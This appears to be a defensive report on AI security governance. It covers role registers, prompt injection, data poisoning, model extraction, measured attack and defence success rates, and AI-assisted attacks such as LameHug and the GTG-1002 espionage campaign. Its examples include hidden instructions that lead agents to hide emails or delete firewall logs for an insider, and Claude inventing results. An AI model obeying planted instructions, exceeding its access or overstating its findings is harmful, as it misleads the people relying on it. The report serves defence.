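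Within one system, the team can compare roles by how many people the worst plausible failure in each would affect and whether anyone could undo it. If someone floods the repairs mailbox and disables the assistant for a morning, every tenant is affected, but staff can go back to answering by hand. A reply that gives a tenant's new address to a violent former partner affects one household, but nobody can take the address back. Where people could come to serious harm, irreversible failures should come before temporary ones that affect more people, so the association should start with the data processor role. If two roles seem equally urgent, it makes sense to begin with a control that helps both. For example, removing the assistant's write access to tenancy records limits the damage from an attacker's instructions and from the assistant's own mistakes.

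### Tool or actor

The line between tool and actor is the hardest to draw because autonomy comes in degrees. NHI Management Group uses three categories: systems that respond, systems that suggest actions for approval, and systems that execute on their own credentials. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes four levels of human involvement in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and Feng and colleagues describe five.

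The names of the levels are easy to confuse. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, has a level called "AI as a consultant", in which the system contributes substantively only when a person calls on it. Feng and colleagues have a level called "user as a consultant", in which the agent leads the work and asks the person for advice. A register entry that contains only the word "consultant" could refer to either level.

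The five-role scheme only requires deciding which side of the line a system falls on for each consequential step. A step is consequential if it changes something that a person would then have to undo or live with, such as making a payment, sending an email or deleting a file. Three tests help with this decision.

The result of the decision test depends on who decides on the step, not on how capable the model is. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision has high autonomy, but it may never take a consequential step if its only tool is a calculator.

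The credentials test checks whose access the software uses. An assistant that uses a clerk's login can do no more than the clerk, while one with its own account may be able to do much more.

The stopping test is whether a person can stop the step in time. If an agent deletes 30 files a minute and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice and react, the agent will have deleted ten files before the supervisor can stop it.

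| Case | Who decides? | Whose credentials? | Can a person stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk reads an assistant's draft and sends it | The clerk | The clerk's | Yes |
| An employee tells a browser agent to "sort out my travel" | The agent, for most steps | The employee's | Only if the employee is watching |
| An update agent deletes logs because a user asked it to | The user | The agent's own | No |
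| An agent issues refunds overnight | The agent | The agent's own | No |

The update agent is an example from the six agencies' guidance. An organisation gives the agent broad write access so that it can install security patches on company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The agent is a tool by the decision test, because a person chose to delete the logs. It is an actor by the credentials test, because it used access that the insider didn't have, and by the stopping test, because nobody who would have objected saw the request before the agent carried it out.

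The register should record both roles. A team that relied only on the decision test would probably treat the event as staff misconduct and leave the agent's permissions unchanged, so another insider could misuse them.

A reasonable rule is to count a system as an actor if any test points that way for a consequential step. The organisation needn't apply every actor control to every actor, so the rule needn't create excessive work or over-control harmless assistants, which NHI Management Group warns against. If the credentials test makes an agent an actor, the organisation can restrict the agent to the rights of whoever is asking, which would have made the log deletion fail. If the stopping test does, the organisation can add an approval or a delay. If the agent decides too much, the organisation can narrow its instructions and available steps.

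Hidden instructions from an attacker complicate the decision test. The US guidance on SI control incidents counts the resulting actions as instructed, but a system's role depends on whether somebody entitled to decide chose the step. An agent that obeys a malicious web page therefore still counts as an actor.

### When to reclassify

A correct register can become wrong without anyone editing it. In the agencies' procurement example, the organisation had checked the agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent. Liu and colleagues call for a reassessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment context change. Four events should prompt the owner to ask the role questions again:

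- **A new tool or permission.** The actor question comes first here. A change that looks minor to the person granting it, such as letting an assistant update a record as well as read it, can turn a tool into an actor.
- **A new data source.** The source may contain confidential data, and it may also let new people put text in front of the model. A shared folder that contractors can edit does both, so the data processor and target entries need another look.
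- **A change of model.** The permissions stay the same, so the roles often do too, but earlier test results may no longer hold. A more capable model may also make use of a permission that the old one never managed to use. With a hosted model, the supplier can make this change without the customer doing anything.
- **Delegation to another agent.** An assistant that can hand tasks to a payments agent can, in effect, make payments. The agencies want every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest risk tier of any agent in it.

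IMDA added advice on change management to the May 2026 version of its framework because small changes can have outsized effects, especially in complex systems. The simplest way to catch these changes is through the existing process for access requests, by requiring the system's owner to answer the role questions again before anyone can close a request for a new permission. Periodic reviews are still necessary because some changes involve no request. For example, staff might start pasting medical details into an assistant introduced for planning rotas.

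### Common errors

The easiest mistake is probably to assign each product only one role, because organisations already have lists of products. A register with exactly as many rows as the software inventory is a sign of this. The opposite mistake is to assign all five roles to every product, which feels safe but leaves the team with no way to set priorities.

NHI Management Group describes another error as the "copilot that quietly became an operator". An assistant at first only makes suggestions, then gains the ability to create tickets, edit records or start automated processes, while the register still lists it as a tool. The team can quickly check for this by searching business records for the assistant's account name in the "last modified by" field. This search will miss an assistant that works through employees' own logins, so the team should also check its tool settings.

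People who approve outputs without reading them are harder to spot because they appear to be following the procedure. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. A 200-word reply takes about 50 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a clerk who typically approves such replies in three seconds isn't reading them.

Override rates are harder to interpret, because a clerk who never overrides anything may be getting good drafts. Suppose 2% of drafts contain an error and the clerk catches every one. The chance of 400 approvals with no override would be 0.98 to the power of 400, or about 0.03%. Such a run almost certainly means that errors are rarer than 2% or that the clerk is missing some. Planting a few wrong drafts, and intercepting them before they reach anyone, would help to show which. If the clerk isn't reading the drafts, the assistant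 is effectively deciding what to send, and the register should list it as an actor even though its settings haven't changed.

### Assessments tied to observable configuration

All of this still depends on assessors' judgement. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, try to base security assessments on files anybody can inspect. An assessor looks in specified places in a project's code repository and scores each control from 0 to 3 against a written guide. For limits on how often people can query a system, for example, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer, and 3 a limit that adapts.

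Software then combines the control scores into a score for each defence in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. Some controls are mandatory for a defence, while others can substitute for each other. The defence gets the weakest mandatory score or the strongest substitute score, whichever is lower. If the mandatory controls score 3 and 1 and the substitutes score 0 and 2, the defence scores 1. Fixed rules then rate how feasible each attack technique is, again from 0 to 3. A technique gets the worst rating, 3, if any of its core defences scores 0. Huang and colleagues keep the scoring guide and the rules together in a versioned policy so another assessor can repeat the calculation.

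They tried the method on frozen versions of five open-source AI projects, using the 15 of its 62 controls that they could observe in a public repository. They then added an automatically generated list of software components and an automated code scan to copies of two of the projects. In each copy, one of the 54 attack techniques became less feasible. The small effect makes sense because neither addition supplied the missing core defences against the most feasible attacks.

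Huang and colleagues also had two assessors separately score the 15 controls for two projects. The assessors agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores and were within one level on 29. Cohen's kappa was 0.41, or between 0.58 and 0.73 with partial credit for near misses. The test was small and covered controls, so it doesn't show whether assessors would agree on roles. The disagreements clustered where a project's documents described a practice but no file showed anyone enforcing it. An assessor assigning roles faces the same difficulty on finding "a manager approves all payments" in a policy document.

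The method moves judgement into the policy rather than removing it. Under the standard rules, 19 of the 54 techniques got the worst rating for one project, KServe. When Huang and colleagues made every control mandatory, all 54 did, although KServe's files were the same. The method also scores a control as 0 if the repository holds no evidence of it, so an organisation that rehearses its incident response but keeps the records elsewhere looks unprepared. Because the experiments gave every attack the same impact, their results can't show which weakness would hurt people most.

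The useful part for role assignment is attaching each answer to a dated file and a written rule. This works well for the credentials test, because permissions are set in configuration. It helps less with the decision test. A settings file can show that the system requires a person's approval, but only the approval times and the planted errors can show whether that person reads what they approve.

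## Protecting an AI system that attackers target

Once the register lists a system as a target, the team has to work out which attacks are feasible. This depends mostly on how much access attackers have. Anyone with an email address can send text to the housing association's repairs assistant. Copying the model behind it would take a huge number of questions, and is a bigger concern for the company that hosts the model than for the association.

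### Attacks and the access they need

| Attack | What the attacker gains | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading input | A wrong prediction, such as a fraudulent payment that passes as genuine | A way to submit inputs, and usually to see the results |
| Direct prompt injection | A model that follows the attacker's typed instructions against its operator's wishes | An account or a public chat window |
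| Indirect prompt injection | A model that follows instructions hidden in an email, web page or file | A way to put text where the model will read it |
| Poisoned training data | A model that has learned errors, or that misbehaves when it meets a chosen trigger | A way to add or change data before training ends |
| Poisoned retrieval data | False answers whenever the model looks up the altered document | A way to edit a source that the model searches |
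| Model extraction | A working imitation of the model | A very large number of queries |
| Recovery of training data | Text the model memorised, or proof that someone's record was in the data | Queries, and preferably the model's confidence scores |
| Resource exhaustion | A slow, unavailable or very expensive service | A way to send many requests, or very long ones |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Some attackers have the whole model, including its weights. Others can only send it inputs, and of these, some see the score it gives each possible output and the rest see only the final answer. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has the whole of it, whereas customers of a hosted model often see only answers, which can be enough for prompt injection.

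A prompt injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when the attacker plants it in something the model reads for someone else. A hostile email to the repairs mailbox is indirect, because the assistant reads it for the association's staff. The clerk who checks the draft may never notice the planted instruction.

The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* treats the poisoning of a model and the hijacking of an agent in use as separate problems. Poisoned retrieval data falls between the two. If someone adds a false entry to the repairs handbook, an assistant that consults the handbook will repeat it, even though the model is unchanged. The association can delete the entry, and the false answers should stop. Repairing a poisoned model may mean retraining it, and someone first has to work out which data to exclude.

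Attackers can do harm by extracting information about training data even when the model leaks no text. Some compare a model's confidence on different records to infer which ones it was trained on. If a clinic trained the model only on records of patients in treatment for addiction, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the data also learns their diagnosis.

### Why a language model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

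Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares prompt injection to a weakness in old telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices. A caller who whistled the right tone could operate the network. Phone companies solved the problem by moving the signals to a separate channel.

Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a surname. The solution was again separation. The program sends its command and the user's text separately, and the database treats the text only as a value, whatever it contains. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent solution.

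The repairs assistant's prompt, including the tenant's email, reaches the language model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model repeatedly predicts a likely next token and adds it to the sequence until the reply is complete. Every token in the sequence can influence the result. Developers can put markers around the email, and training can make the model much less likely to follow instructions between them, but this is a learned tendency that no part of the software enforces.

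An attacker therefore needs wording that makes a planted instruction look like part of the job. In one successful attack that Nasr and colleagues describe, the planted text presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before it could help the user. Reminding the agent to focus on the user's request didn't stop the attack, because the attacker's task seemed to be part of that request.

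David C would treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixable, so designers should limit what a successful attack can do. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology.

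### A fraud classifier and a language-model assistant

A bank's fraud classifier is much harder to redirect. It takes a fixed set of facts about a payment, such as the amount, time and country, and returns a score. Fraudsters can still probe it with test payments, and each fraud it misses costs the bank money. But no payment will make the classifier reveal a customer's address, because it can only return a score.

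The repairs assistant accepts any text and can produce any text, so an attacker can change which task it performs as well as the answer it gives. The damage also depends on what the assistant can access, which mainly concerns its role as an actor.

The bank also finds out about its mistakes more easily. Customers report payments they didn't make, and the bank can compare those reports with the classifier's scores. The user of a hijacked assistant may notice nothing to report. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email assistant that obeys a planted instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

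A system labelled "predictive" may be a conventional classifier or a language model, and the two are open to different attacks. If an employer's CV screener is a conventional classifier that uses years of experience and exam results, an applicant can mislead it only by changing those facts. If a language model reads the CV, the applicant can also hide an instruction in white text on a white page.

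### Matching controls to attacks

Controls in italics depend on how a model behaves. The others rely on ordinary security and data management, and most would be familiar to a security team that has never worked with AI.

| Attack | Prevent | Limit | Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading input | *Training on misleading examples* | A fixed rule or a person checks large decisions | Compare predictions with later outcomes |
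| Direct prompt injection | *Training to put the operator's instructions first* | No secrets in the instructions; only the user's own access | Log prompts and failed actions |
| Indirect prompt injection | *Marking outside text; training to ignore instructions in it* | Only the sender's rights; fixed rules on actions | *A second model that flags suspicious text*; alerts on failed actions |
| Poisoned training data | Restrict who can change the data | Keep earlier versions of data and model | Integrity checks; the same test set before and after training |
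| Poisoned retrieval data | Restrict who can edit the sources | Keep public and internal sources apart | Alerts on unexpected edits |
| Model extraction | Verify customers' identities | Query limits; less detail in answers | Look for systematic mass querying |
| Recovery of training data | Leave personal data out of training | Hide confidence scores | Search outputs for known training records |
| Resource exhaustion | Require users to sign in | Limits on length, volume and spending | Alerts on unusual cost |

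To defend against indirect injection, David C mainly emphasises safeguards that don't involve a model, and recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The repairs assistant could then access only the sender's tenancy record, so an attacker who hijacked it would gain little. The association would also have to verify who sent each email, since a fraudster can forge a tenant's address.

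Microsoft uses both kinds of control, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It marks untrusted text with a technique called spotlighting and runs a detector called Prompt Shields. It has also developed FIDES, which tracks where data came from and uses fixed rules to decide what the data may influence, a method called information-flow control. FIDES can still work when an attacker fools the model, if the rules are right and the software labels the data correctly. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

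Usage limits can fail in less obvious ways. Suppose imitating a model takes a million answers and each account may ask 1,000 questions a day. One account would need nearly three years, but 500 accounts would need only two days, so the limit depends on checking who opens accounts. A spending cap on the repairs assistant protects the budget, but an attacker who uses up the cap by nine in the morning shuts down the service for the rest of the day.

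Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has added another obstacle to extraction. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that newer customer accounts can't edit the model's earlier context. Anthropic says this makes large-scale distillation (training a new model on another model's answers) harder. The article gives no measure of how much harder.

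### Measured defences against prompt injection

Most of the published measurements concern prompt injection, and the results depend heavily on who is attacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes experiments from January 2025 on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent worked in AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, files and calendars, where it had to complete a normal task while reading data that contained an attack. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tested them on another, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

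The model was the same in both cases, so the jump from 11% to 81% shows how weak the old attacks were. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulated bank, travel service and messaging system, although their designers had built them for the simulated office. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model and the percentages are out of date, but later studies found the same gap.

Nasr and colleagues wrote or tuned attacks for each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Spotlighting and a related method, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, both let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. An automated search that adapted to the defences got past both more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a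 lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, however much computing that took. A small housing association may never face such a determined attacker, but a bank should expect one.

People can be as inventive as automated searches. In Dziemian and colleagues' study, 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without leaving any sign in the agent's final reply. They succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, they could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn to deceive the agent, whereas a real attacker may be able to continue the conversation.

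CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat more robust models tended to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. An organisation with a less robust model therefore has to worry about attacks that people developed against more robust ones.

Newer models resist attacks better. Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 includes results on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a later competition. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 0.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, but it tested Claude without additional safeguards, while the rival models may have had some, which if anything would have favoured the rivals.

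OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is far lower. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to find prompt injections. GPT-Red is rewarded for breaking other models, and those models are rewarded for resisting. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios it tried against the older GPT-5.1, but its direct injections now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol in only 0.05% of attempts. OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so the 0.05% figure measures resistance to an attacker the model was trained against. The attacks in Anthropic's test were indirect and came from people, so 3.1% is the more relevant figure for an assistant that reads strangers' emails.

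Safeguards around a model can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic tested browser agents in 129 simulated settings, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. Anthropic then added one layer that inspects incoming text and another that blocks dangerous actions. The rate fell to 0.08% for Opus 4.8 and to zero for Opus 5, so the older model with safeguards did much better than the newer one without them. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed one attack in ten, and the misses were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get through. But a text that gets past one layer may be more likely to get past the other.

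The safeguards did less in Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the inspection layer alone reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 7.1% to 5.1%. The description "with safeguards" is therefore useful only if the supplier explains which ones.

A model's settings also affect how vulnerable it is to attack, though not always in the same direction. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests in which attackers tried to persuade 15 models to break their rules. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks made over extended conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. In Anthropic's tests, the equivalent mode made Opus 4.8 safer when it wrote code but more vulnerable when it used a browser.

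Cisco, which sells security products, also compared single messages with whole conversations. The success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% to 24.7% when attackers could continue after a refusal. On Amazon's Nova Micro it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, so a single-message test can understate or overstate how often attacks succeed over a whole conversation.

A model can resist prompt injections well and still comply with harmful requests from its users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. As an agent, though, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A buyer worried about hostile emails should look at the injection results, and one worried about dishonest staff should look at the refusal results.

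### Why one success rate misleads

Claude Opus 4.5 has at least three published success rates for prompt injection without extra safeguards. The rate was 0.5% in the public competition, which counted all of the beginners' failed experiments. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7% for a single attempt with attacks that the security company Gray Swan rated as very strong. Anthropic reported 8.0% for an automated attacker that had 100 attempts at each browser task. All three can be correct because each averages over a different set of attacks.

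Even a rate that suits the organisation's circumstances describes only one attempt, and attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a defence stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once.

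Attempts are rarely independent, because one failure usually gives some information about the next attempt. Results from several of the tests can be compared with the formula's predictions. CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, and VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. The other rows use The Decoder's figures and Anthropic's benchmark.

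| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen use | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
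| Claude Opus 5, competition attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success every time, probably because p is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose a model never falls for an attack in one scenario and falls for it 2% of the time in another. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The actual chance is zero in the first scenario and about 87% in the second, which averages about 43%.

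When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 14 screen-use scenarios, with 200 attack attempts in each, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes came in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If attempts in that scenario were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. The low overall rate is therefore little comfort to an organisation whose system resembles that scenario.

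The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because p rises over repeated attempts if the attacker learns from each refusal. In the public competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of overall improvement. However, contestants kept switching between models and scenarios, which could hide individual learning.

Some attackers can try many targets once instead of trying one repeatedly, because they may not care whose agents they hijack. Anthropic points out that one instruction planted on a public web page can affect every agent that reads the page. If 1,000 agents read it and the attack succeeds 0.2% of the time, the attacker can expect to hijack two of them.

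Detection works against repeated attempts, because each failure is a chance to catch the attacker. David C suggests watching for failed actions, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Suppose each failed attempt has probability d of raising an alert that ends the attack. However long the attacker is willing to continue, the chance of success before an alert is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d)

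With p = 1% and d = 5%, the attacker's chance of success is about 17%, compared with 63% for 100 unmonitored attempts. The calculation assumes that somebody acts on the alert and that the attacker can't return under another name, but it suggests that a modest alarm can reduce the risk more than a small improvement in the model. Halving p to 0.5% without an alarm would still give an attacker with 100 attempts a 39% chance.

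### Evidence that the protection works

The most useful evidence comes from repeated tests in which the attackers know the defence and can adapt to it. The tests should use the organisation's own configuration, including its instructions, data sources and permissions. A report should state the number of attempts per scenario, the average result and the result for the worst scenario. CAISI recommends separate results for each harmful task, because a combined attack success rate counts sending a harmless email to a stranger the same as running a malicious program.

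The number of attacks in a report is less informative than it appears, and their variety probably matters more. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more prompt injections left some agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates within each model and scenario from their results, so two attacks that differed by a comma would count as two. OpenAI rewards its attacker, GPT-Red, for finding new weaknesses as the defenders improve, and its models have improved with training on GPT-Red's attacks.

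A system can have a real weakness even if no attack succeeds in testing. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. If the housing association sends its assistant 300 test emails with harmless planted instructions, such as a request to include a particular word in the reply, and the assistant ignores them all, the true rate for attacks of that kind could still be 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The test also doesn't cover kinds of attack that the association didn't think of. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including one that it says no other known benchmark had broken.

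Query logs can show that someone is probing the system, or that one customer is querying it in the systematic pattern that model extraction requires. They can't rule out a successful attack, because a planted instruction and the action it causes may both look ordinary. Logs also contain whatever people typed, so the association has to protect them as carefully as the tenancy records.

Integrity checks provide the strongest evidence that nobody has tampered with stored data and models. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from a file's contents, and any later change to the file will almost certainly produce a different code. If the repairs handbook's current hash matches the one the association recorded, nobody has altered the handbook since then. But a hash can't show that the contents were trustworthy when it was recorded. If someone poisoned the handbook in March and the association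 recorded its first hash in April, the check will still pass.

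## Handling AI used as a tool by staff and by attackers

A chatbot that helps a clerk write a polite letter can also help a fraudster write a convincing one. An organisation has to plan for its own staff, its security team and its attackers all using similar models, and it has much less control over some of these users than over others. (NIST's draft profile covers defenders and attackers under Defend and Thwart.)

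| Who uses the AI | Who controls the model | Who sees the prompts | Who can stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, through an approved service | The provider, with some settings left to the employer | The provider, and the employer if it keeps logs | Either of them |
| Staff, through personal accounts | The provider | The provider | The provider; the employer can only block the service on its own devices and network |
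| Defenders | The security team or its supplier | The security team, and any outside company that runs the model | The security team |
| Attackers, through a commercial service | The provider, unless the attacker gets past its safeguards | The provider | The provider |
| Attackers, with someone else's access key | The provider, with the same exception | The provider, under the key owner's name | The provider or the key's owner |
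| Attackers, on their own machines | The attacker | The attacker | Nobody, short of seizing the machines |

### Staff who rely on AI output

Staff can cause harm with an AI tool even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a housing officer asks a chatbot to summarise a surveyor's 40-page report on damp, and the summary leaves out a sentence warning that a bedroom ceiling may fall. The officer books a routine repair. An omission like this is harder to catch than an invented fact because the summary contains no false statement to check, so only someone who reads the original report will find it.

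Code can work and still be insecure. An employee might ask a chatbot for a small web page where tenants enter a reference number to see when a repair is due. The page works with every number the employee tries, but it also shows another tenant's address and appointment to anyone who changes the last digit, because the code doesn't check who is asking.

The employer can start by approving particular uses instead of whole products. The housing officer can't tell from "Staff may use the chatbot" whether it is suitable for safety reports. A clearer rule would be "Staff may use the chatbot to summarise surveys, but must read the surveyor's recommendations before booking work." An outright ban may only push people towards personal accounts, where the employer can't see the prompts or what confidential data they contain.

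Before approving a use, the employer can test the product on, say, 100 past cases with known answers. If three of the 100 summaries contain a serious error and staff will produce 500 a week, the employer should expect about 15 such summaries a week and decide who will catch them. It should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

Reviewing every answer would take too much staff time. The security company Check Point collects data on its customers' AI use. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that the average employee wrote 78 prompts in those two months. At five minutes per answer, an organisation with 1,000 employees would need 6,500 hours to check them all, or about 20 people working full time.

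How carefully staff review AI output should therefore depend on the consequences of an error. The author of an internal email can glance over the chatbot's rewording. A letter that ends a tenancy needs to be checked against the tenancy file, preferably by someone other than the person who asked the chatbot for it.

Tests of AI-written code have to include misuse. For example, a tester of the repairs page would sign in as one tenant and try to open another tenant's record. If the same model writes the code and the tests, it may leave the same case out of both. An employee who runs a script once on a copy of a spreadsheet can skip most of this, but code that strangers can reach should go through the same review and security scan as code written by a human developer.

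### AI for defence, and the cost of its errors

Security teams use AI to sort alerts, look for intruders and find weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) urges them to experiment with it, and describes how Anthropic used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from its investigation of the campaign. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the report also says that when the attackers used Claude, it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, including login details that didn't work. The same fault in a defender's tool could lead analysts to investigate an intrusion that never happened.

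Attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company records 10,000 unusual events a day, of which ten are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events will catch nine attacks, miss one and raise about 100 false alarms. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the alarms will take up about 27 hours of analysts' time a day, and analysts may stop looking closely because about 11 in 12 are false.

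The company could make the detector less sensitive, so that it catches 80% of attacks and flags only 0.1% of harmless events. It would raise eight true alarms and about ten false ones. Each day, this would save nearly 23 hours of work, worth roughly £900 at £40 an hour, but miss one more attack. The change saves money only if an average missed attack costs less than £900. That may be true of crude phishing emails, but it is very unlikely for intrusions into the payroll system, so the company should set the sensitivity separately for each.

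False alarms are easy to count if analysts record how each alert turned out. Missed attacks are harder to count because nobody investigates them. The team could check a random sample of the events the detector dismissed, but finding no attacks in a sample of 300 would still be consistent with one missed attack in every 100 dismissed events, or nearly 100 a day. Staging harmless attacks gives a better estimate of the detection rate. If the detector catches 45 of 50 staged attacks, its true rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 79% and 96%. As with tests for prompt injection, the staged attacks should vary.

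### How much of an attack the AI carries out

The Sophos taxonomy divides malicious use of AI into three levels of autonomy. In an AI-generated attack, a model produces a phishing message, fake website, code or similar material, which a person then uses. In an AI-augmented attack, the model works while the attack is under way, for example by imitating a manager's voice on a phone call. In an AI-orchestrated attack, a person sets the goal and an agent carries out most of the steps.

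Defenders need to change least for AI-generated attacks, but they should expect more campaigns, more variants of each, and attackers to adapt faster when one fails. A filter that blocks one exact message will therefore lose value sooner than a rule that staff must confirm every change of bank details by phone.

One AI-augmented attack used LameHug, a program that steals documents. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from Ukraine's communications security service, describes emails to government bodies that appeared to come from a ministry representative. The attachment installed LameHug, which used a language model to generate commands, gathered information about the computer, and sent copies of documents to the attackers. SSSCIP links the attack with "moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group under the control of Russian special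 services. Google Cloud reports that Google's threat researchers separately identified APT28 using the same program, which they call PROMPTSTEAL.

MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) describes the LAMEHUG malware as the first known to build AI directly into its attack, but SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a program called MalTerminal as potentially the earliest example.

Sophos notes that LameHug's commands varied from one victim's computer to another, which makes the malware harder to recognise from its code alone. But it had to contact a model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Splunk's *Analytics Story* says such traffic is abnormal in most company networks. This traffic will become a weaker sign of an attack as companies adopt more AI, and Check Point already counts an average of ten generative AI tools per organisation. A security team can keep some of the signal's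 value by listing which machines and programs should contact which AI services. For example, the list might allow a developer's laptop to contact Hugging Face, but probably not the payroll server.

Malware of this kind usually has to contain an access key for the model and some written prompts, and defenders can search for both. SentinelOne's researchers searched a year of samples on VirusTotal, a shared collection of suspicious files, and found over 7,000 that contained AI access keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so a key alone is weak evidence of an attack. The researchers also looked for prompts and used a language model to assess whether they were malicious. If the provider cancels the key, the malware loses its source of commands.

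Anthropic's 2025 report describes an AI-orchestrated campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. In September 2025, the company detected the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agent spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

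Those figures come from Anthropic's account of its own logs. Check Point notes that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because Anthropic published no technical traces that other defenders could look for. Like the housing officer, the attackers had to check Claude's claims before they could rely on them.

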